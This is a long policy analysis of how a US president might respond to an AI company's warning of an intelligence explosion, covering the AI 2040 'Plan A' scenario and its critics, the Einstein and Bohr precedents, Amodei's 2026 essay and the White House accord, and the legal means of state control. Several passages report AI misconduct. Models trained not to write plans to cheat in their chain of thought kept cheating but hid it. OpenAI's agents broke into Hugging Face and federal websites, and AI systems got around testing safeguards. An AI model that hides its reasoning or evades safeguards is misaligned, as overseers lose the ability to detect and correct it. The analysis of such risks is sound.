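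Given these lead times, verification technology might just be ready by the end of a seventeen-month explosion if work began on the first day, but almost no time would be left for negotiation. New supply chains would not be ready. An early warning is therefore most useful to a government that has already prepared and needs to know when to act. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers much of this preparation, including better government expertise, verification research and greater resilience to disruption, and a president could start all of it without a warning from any company.

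### Plan A, a worked example

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks a wise president should do. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year scenario, but this one is a recommendation, which the group calls Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

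American presidential candidates debate five options in 2028. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Plan C slows down by a few months, and Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, from tighter export controls to sabotage. Plan S shuts down AI development by international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe systems. Plan A is a deal with China to continue development slowly and in the open.

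The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. Next they look for the existing chips, using sales records and searching for data centres, which are hard to hide when they are the size of a town. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips go into licensed data centres that both sides may inspect. Companies publish everything they do at the sites used for research and training. Customers' conversations with AI are handled at separate sites and stay private. Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and stop in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They spend several years using those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to build smarter AI safely.

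The hidden 1.5% of chips limits how long the plan can last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an explosion of its own, though in *additional research for plan a* the group admits to substantial uncertainty about covert projects. Treaties also tend to collapse eventually, and a later collapse would be more dangerous because the world would have more chips. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. With a hundred times the computing power, an explosion that would have taken a year could take five weeks. The plan therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. A cruder alternative is for America to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build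 its own in Canada, where each could easily seize the other's.

The monitoring is cheap compared with the stakes. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The politics are harder. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the odds of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, though he still prefers the plan to the alternatives.

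The scenario assumes that America chooses wisely, while other countries act in their own interests. It also assumes there is enough time, and there may not be. In August Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median estimate had moved to about 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a forecast update that the AI Futures Project published in November, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An explosion in 2027 would be over before the president in Plan A is elected.

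In Alexander's account, a series of public shocks, such as the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, persuades the government that it has lost control. The president acts because of these shocks, not because a company confided in him. Plan A is therefore good evidence that a president would need years of preparation, but weaker evidence that a private briefing would make him start preparing.

### What critics say about the plan

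Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a danger shared by the United States and China does not give them a deal both would accept. China would want American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, important verification work has not started or is not on track, and that by its analysis the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. He thinks the destruction switches might tempt one side to strike first or to act on a false alarm.

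His most relevant point is that a president who fully understood the warning would still need many other people to act, and they would need reasons that the president could share. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the lawsuits, and the Senate must consent to treaties. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, advance notifications and limited inspections of civilian data centres.

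Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has elaborate arrangements for destroying computers but almost none for settling disputes. In the plan, when the two governments disagree about a risky training method in 2031, the American president phones Xi Jinping and they shout, threaten and bargain until both agree to ban it. The critic also doubts that China, which leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, would think it needed saving from decline, and fears that inspectors' access to data centres would let governments spy on nearly everyone. A member of the Plan A team replied that even loosely structured bargaining would be better than what exists now, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the other options. He conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were confident of catching up, but thought America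 would then have more reason to sign.

Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work. He regrets that in the scenario almost nothing important happens until China agrees. One idea on the group's list is to make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A president who had been warned could pursue that without waiting for China, though he would probably need Congress.

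### Would officials make AI less safe?

All of this assumes the government would use its powers sensibly. Kokotajlo told Patel in 2025 that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI safety and companies lack the right incentives, which he called "a terrible situation".

Dwarkesh Patel described how a well-meant rule could backfire. OpenAI had found that its models often reveal a plan to cheat in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. When researchers trained the models not to write such things, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If a government department heavily punished any company that caught its AI saying it wanted to take over, the company's easiest response would be to train the AI to stop saying so. Officials would count the change as progress, but the company would have destroyed one of the few signs that its AI was dangerous. Since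 researchers learn something new about these systems every few weeks, Patel thought it might be wiser to leave such decisions to the companies.

Kokotajlo had worried about that example, but he still didn't trust the companies to decide for themselves while they were racing each other. He and Alexander preferred transparency rules over rules that dictate methods. Companies would have to protect whistleblowers and publish their safety case, which is their argument that an AI system is safe. Alexander suspected that companies would publish a version written for show, but thought outside researchers could embarrass them by pointing out its flaws. Kokotajlo hoped that 100 to 500 alignment experts in different organisations would work on the problem together, instead of about ten inside the leading company.

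He later applied the same reasoning to the regulators. He told Lawfare that an agency has only a few people, who may lack expertise or be captured by the companies they regulate. If companies published their research activity, outsiders could judge it and would notice if officials punished one company for something they let another do. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Friedman answers that outside experts can supply knowledge but not legal authority or enforcement, so the government still has to be competent.

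Patel's example is a good argument against punishing what an AI says, but not against letting officials know what it says. A rule could instead require companies to keep the chain of thought intact and report alarming statements, and punish companies for hiding such statements but not for finding them. Writing that rule takes people who know how the training works, and governments need time to hire them or to place auditors where they can learn. If the White House first hears of an intelligence explosion when it is well under way, and wants an order ready for the president to sign by the end of the week, it is much more likely to produce the rule Patel fears.

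A leader with more time could still make bad decisions. Patel pointed out that some people who saw the danger of COVID-19 early also called for strict lockdowns that they later regretted. Small changes in the *AI 2027* story lead to very different endings, so he distrusted drastic measures that make sense in only one version of it. Kokotajlo and Alexander both agreed. On that view, a president who received an early warning should begin with auditors, verification research and vaccine factories, which would be useful even if the company was wrong.

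## How have leaders responded when warned?

As far as outsiders know, no company has privately told a president that an intelligence explosion is under way. The closest case was in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Two weeks later he had dinner with President Trump, who had already rejected his advice to slow down. Warnings about the atomic bomb are much better documented. Scientists took them to Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 and 1944. He acted slowly on the first and rejected the second.

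### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for years and feared what Germany might do with the discovery. In July 1939 he and his colleague Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein. At first they meant to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had rich uranium mines. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, offered to take him a letter.

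Einstein signed the letter, dated 2 August. He wrote that physicists would probably soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, and that this could conceivably lead to extremely powerful bombs, though that was much less certain. He thought a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help them find money for experiments. He also mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Like a company briefing the White House, the physicists were asking for help as well as giving a warning.

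War broke out in Europe before Sachs could get an appointment, and he did not see President Roosevelt until 11 October. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt quickly grasped that the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing America up, and told an aide that the matter required action. Ten days later a new Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting.

After that, little happened for a long time. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, was a cautious government scientist, and its first grant was $6,000 for materials. Einstein wrote again in March 1940. In the summer of 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their report to Briggs, who put it in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew to America in August to find out why nobody had replied, and discovered that the committee's members had not seen it. Vannevar Bush, who by then ran America's wartime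 research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. The army took charge in 1942, and at the end of that year Roosevelt approved construction on a full industrial scale.

Roosevelt made his first serious commitment almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit, and the full programme came more than three years after it. A government that moved at the same pace would still be handing out small grants at the end of the seventeen months that Chan and colleagues' figures allow.

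Some of the delay was reasonable. In 1939 many physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, if it would work at all. Opinion changed mainly because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham in early 1940, calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium might be enough. But scientific doubt was not the reason Briggs left the British reports in his safe. Sachs had convinced Roosevelt in one afternoon, but Roosevelt then gave the job to Briggs, who felt no urgency. A company that briefs a president would do well to ask which official will handle the matter afterward.

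The physicists also lost control of what they had started. They had written because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one, and it had surrendered by the time the American bomb was ready. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. About 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed it, but it did not reach Truman before he made the decision. Einstein never worked on the bomb, because Army intelligence had refused him a security clearance in 1940. He said after the war that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail.

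### Bohr's appeal for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied atomic bomb project. He soon concluded that the bomb would work and that the greater danger would come later, in an arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought that before using the bomb, America and Britain should tell Stalin it existed, without explaining how to make it, and propose international control while the three countries were still allies. He feared that the Soviet government would treat any such proposal as a threat if it came after they had used the bomb.

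Bohr approached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. Frankfurter reported that the president was worried about the problem and would welcome British ideas about it, so Bohr went to London. He met Winston Churchill for about half an hour on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent much of the time arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr, who was known for speaking quietly and indirectly, never got his main point across. When Bohr asked whether he might write to him, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to receive a letter, but not one about politics.

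Roosevelt was much friendlier. He talked with Bohr for more than an hour on 26 August and left Bohr with the impression that he agreed. Three weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill approved a short secret memorandum that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. It also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians, whose spies had already told Moscow about the project. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see how close he was to a serious crime.

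Roosevelt may have changed his mind after their August meeting, or he may just have been charming to a famous visitor. Either way, Bohr left without knowing what Roosevelt really thought. An executive who leaves the Oval Office feeling that the president has understood may not know either.

Churchill and Roosevelt, who knew more about the bomb project than almost anyone, disagreed with Bohr about what to do, not about the physics. Because he wanted to tell more people about the project, they began to see him as a security risk. An AI company that advised a president to share the news with Congress, allies or China might get a similar reception.

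### The Mythos briefings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding software flaws, the company at first gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials, and its co-founder Jack Clark soon confirmed that it had briefed the Trump administration.

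The warning concerned one model and one kind of danger, and officials took it seriously. By June they were willing to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models. Scott Alexander had expected hacking to alarm governments early. Officials can understand that a machine can break into a bank without having a theory of AI progress, and government security specialists can test its hacking ability themselves.

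The response also shows that this White House can act quickly and forcefully on AI, so its reaction to Amodei in September needs some explanation other than a general reluctance to interfere.

### Amodei's essay and the dinner

Amodei had been issuing warnings all year. In a 38-page essay published in January, he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" that its institutions might not be ready for (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared those institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

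Amodei was more specific in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement, said it was starting to happen across the industry, and warned that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. This is close to what a company would tell a president at the start of an intelligence explosion, but Amodei said it publicly.

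He also pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could make a serious failure much less likely.

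Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting it, and that it would still seem fast.

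The essay appeared on 12 September. *“Let’s go and let’s win”: Trump dined with Anthropic’s Amodei* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in a string of social media posts, one of which named Amodei. On 27 September the two men had dinner at the White House, their first one-on-one meeting. A few hours earlier, Trump told reporters that they would discuss the slowdown and that his position was "Let's go and let's win."

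Trump had announced his answer before the dinner began, and he and Amodei were already at odds. Constantin reports that on the Friday before the dinner, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Somebody had also sent the White House a brief against Amodei, which Axios reviewed. It accused him of "a long record of attacking Trump" and of having deep ties to the Democrats, and it presented Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Amodei did not trust the president. The brief was not an internal White House document, and nobody has established who wrote it. Because it attacked Amodei personally, a president who believed it would have had a reason to ignore him even if every number in his essay was right.

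### The White House lunch

Two days later Trump hosted a lunch for the industry. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported 31 guests, including Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The timing made it harder to argue that AI was harmless. Over the weekend OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, and on the Monday it cancelled the release of its latest model.

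Trump and six executives (Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai) signed a one-page statement of principles, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Several of the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

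Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and said that under the accord the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), and talked of naming a committee of about ten people to oversee it. On the same day, he promised that he would "never stifle" AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Amodei told reporters that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

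The accord took up a weakened form of Amodei's first step and left the harder ones alone.

| What Amodei had asked for | Where the White House stood at the end of September |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside every leading company, with governments requiring it | A voluntary promise to use an external auditor, with no penalties and no timeline |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress, agreed between companies with government help | Trump promised not to limit AI development |
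| An attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments | A channel with China for handling AI incidents; Trump said he did not want to do more because America was leading |

Amodei's essay may not have caused any of this. The agreement with China came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before, and Congress was already pressing for more oversight. Still, seventeen days after the essay, Amodei signed a document that let the president say the industry was policing itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of trusting the companies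 that much when their systems had just been caught hacking.

### What unnamed people reported

The public statements and the signed text don't explain how the accord came about, so reporters relied on anonymous sources. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, by Ashley Gold of Semafor, cites a person familiar with the matter who traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the state dinner for Xi. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that two other people confirmed the story to Semafor and that five people then gave Politico much the same account. According to these accounts, Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Zuckerberg said publicly that the accord was "a start" and that the whole industry could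 agree to it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although the heads of both were at the table.

The evidence for the confrontation with Amodei is thinner. Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, Huang and other technology leaders challenged Amodei at the lunch about his public warnings, just after the executives had agreed to sign. He reportedly answered that it was important to be honest. These sources may well have been in the room, and if so they were not neutral.

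Even without that story, Amodei was clearly competing with advisers who had better access. The seating chart that Trump posted put Huang on his right and Musk on his left. AFP describes Huang and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as advising the president. Huang has said publicly that he wants no new AI laws, and since he sells the chips, a slowdown would probably cost his company a lot of money. But Amodei has interests too. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a suspicious president could read as a request for protection from competitors. A president who cannot judge the technical argument has to choose between experts who all stand to gain, and will tend to listen to the ones he already likes.

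Their views may change. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who works for Zuckerberg as Meta's chief AI officer, had warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that people were unlikely to keep control of unrestrained recursive self-improvement. A president who heard the same warning from companies that usually disagree would find it harder to dismiss as one man's politics.

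### "Super intelligence"

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. Axios reported that Huang was leading the push for the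 new name.

Trump's response to the word "superintelligence" bears on how a president might hear a warning. Researchers have used the word for decades to mean AI far beyond human ability, usually to frighten people, but Trump took it up as praise. He constantly says that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and he does not seem to doubt it, but he rejected the inference that it is therefore dangerous. Dwarkesh Patel had wondered whether a president would understand how capable AI was becoming. Trump's response suggests that a president might understand this fairly well and be delighted by it.

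The order also makes the term "super intelligence" (SI) less clear. Stanciuc explains that SI now means whatever American law already defines as AI, while the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. For now, a program that recommends films arguably counts as super intelligence. A company that told an official it was months away from superintelligence might first have to explain that it was not using the order's definition. Giella found that agencies were still confused about the term in December.

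In early December Trump repeated that he preferred the new name, but added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." He had not talked that way in September, though one aside is weak evidence that his view had changed.

### What other heads of government said

Amodei and others gave their warnings in public, so leaders outside Washington heard them too. On 21 September, six days before the dinner, a group of these leaders issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the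 next day, 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The signatories wanted action because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computers, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace society's ability to manage it. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with sufficient access. They also called on governments to share reports of serious incidents, and on members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". If such an institution existed, it would be an obvious place to report an intelligence explosion.

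These leaders took the warnings more seriously than Trump did, but they also had less to lose by doing so. Neither the United States nor China signed the original statement, and those two countries are home to nearly all the companies that could set off an intelligence explosion. The prime minister of Iceland gives up nothing by asking OpenAI to slow down, and the signatories did not ask for even that. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the statement but argued in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel 2026) that governments needed to go further, with binding oversight and immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which the UN's human rights chief had also urged. He added that governments must not shield the companies from liability in return.

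A second statement, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. It begins by stating a shared responsibility to build AI that is safe and widely available, and calls responsible development an unprecedented driver of progress. Seven weeks after the first call, these governments had still only issued declarations. Anthropic moved faster on its own, and by the end of November Amodei had announced a delay to its next model.

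### Why none of these cases is a clean test

A company would like to know whether a president who learned in private that an intelligence explosion had begun would believe it and act sensibly. None of these cases tests that question apart from other factors.

Einstein asked Roosevelt to start a project that cost little at first and promised a weapon in a world already at war. Bohr wanted leaders to share a secret, and Amodei wanted them to slow down. Leaders may have turned both men down because they didn't want to make those sacrifices, regardless of how credible they found the men. If so, a president's response to a warning about an intelligence explosion would depend heavily on whether the company asked for faster permits or a pause, and its executives would notice which request was better received.

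Amodei also presented his facts and his policy recommendation together, in public. By the time he reached the White House, Trump had already committed to a position on the policy, and backing down would have meant conceding to a critic. A private briefing in August, with Anthropic's internal data and no recommendation, might have gone better, but it might also have gone the same way or led to an order to hurry. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents also make the effect of Amodei's warning harder to judge, because they were in the news throughout September and would have put pressure on Trump whatever Amodei wrote.

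The atomic bomb is flawed evidence for a different reason. People remember Einstein's letter because the bomb worked. Presidents receive many alarming letters, most of them wrong, and the ones they rightly ignored are mostly forgotten. Historians also disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered, since the British findings of 1941 might have led to an American programme without it.

In these cases, governments moved furthest when officials had evidence they could check for themselves, such as Frisch and Peierls's calculations, which other physicists could repeat, or a model that found security flaws in real software. Amodei's claim about acceleration is much harder to check. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, gave a range rather than a single figure.

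## Would the government take control?

A president who believed such a warning might decide that the company should no longer control its own AI. In 2026 the American government exerted some control over AI companies without owning any of them. It influenced when the public could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it threatened to make Anthropic work for the military on the Pentagon's terms. As far as outsiders know, neither company had by then told the president that an intelligence explosion was beginning.

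### What the law allows

| Form of control | Legal basis in the United States | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms, including security rules and staff clearances | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | The company can refuse and lose the business |
| Exclusion from government systems | Two procurement laws on supply chain risk | Other customers can keep buying |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The act concerns foreigners' access, though a broad order can close a model to everyone |
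| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The power is clear for existing products and doubtful for new ones |
| Compulsory licensing of models | None | Congress would have to pass a law |
| Seizure or ownership | An act of Congress, or a deal with the owners | The government must pay for what it takes |

Contracts are the government's easiest route to control. The government can ask for almost anything as a condition of doing business, including placing its own security staff on the company's premises, though the company can decline, at least in principle. The fictional president in *AI 2027* relies mainly on contracts.

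The Defense Production Act is more forceful, though its reach depends on what the president demands. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes its everyday use as queue-jumping, in which a company must fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Under the act, the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Its wording might allow the president to reassign data centres from one AI company to another. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how courts would treat such an order. Under a separate part of the act, President Biden required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. His order no longer applies, but a president who suspected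 an intelligence explosion could issue a similar one.

It is less clear whether the government can demand something the company doesn't sell. Suppose the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude without the contractual limits on its use. The Pentagon could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, while Anthropic could answer that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like demanding a new product, and it might violate the First Amendment if courts treat training choices as expression. A company would probably obey a formal order under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a judge to block it within days.

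Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act only to September 2026, but the administration was still relying on it in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

A president would need Congress's approval to seize a company outright. Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so without a law authorizing it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. The American Bazaar's *Trump, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meet for White House dinner* (2026) reported that Anthropic's planned sale of shares could value it at more than $1 trillion, so Congress would have to approve a very large sum to buy it.

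### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious attempt at state control so far began as a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

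Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February, gave him until the 27th to accept, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on the 26th. The administration then apparently dropped that threat, Lawfare reported, and instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. The label is meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the label fitted badly with the earlier threat, since the government can hardly call a product too dangerous to use and also so essential that the company must be forced to provide it.

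Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon had issued designations against the company under two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026) notes that a California judge, Rita Lin, suspended one of the designations on 26 March. She struck it down completely in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

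Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. The military and its contractors could exclude Claude from Pentagon work, but Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

Anthropic showed that a company can refuse the Pentagon and survive, but it was also easy to replace. By late February, Rozenshtein noted, its main competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's conditions for unclassified projects, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified ones too. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have no comparable competitor, so its refusal would hurt the government more and make a takeover more tempting.

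The courts were slow compared with an intelligence explosion. The appeals court ruled seven months after Hegseth's deadline. On Chan and colleagues' figures, AI research could go from about twice its normal speed to ten times in roughly that long. The California judge acted within a month, so courts can protect a company temporarily, but a president who expected to win eventually might not mind waiting.

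### Nineteen days without Fable

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of AI systems' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Companies may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

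Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The economist Tyler Cowen explained in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that the only practical way to comply was to take the models down.

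Commerce often writes privately to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

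The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of why it happened. Officials believed that users had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5, and one told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had made the decision without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and that its bad relationship with Anthropic made its motives impossible to judge. The government may have been right about the danger, but it published neither the letter nor its evidence at the time, so outsiders had little way to check.

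After two weeks of talks, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It then lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The government therefore gained a say over future models, and Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do what it had agreed.

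### A licence in all but name

OpenAI had meanwhile told officials about its next model, GPT-5.6, before launching it. At the government's request, it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. This was the closest event in 2026 to a test of whether a company loses control by telling the government in advance, and it delayed OpenAI's broad launch by about two weeks.

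Even a short delay is expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that companies earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the nineteen days Anthropic lost were about a sixth of it. A government can therefore put a lot of pressure on a company by delaying it, even if it owns no shares in the company.

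Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare. He made the fuller case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the government now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. The scheme is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

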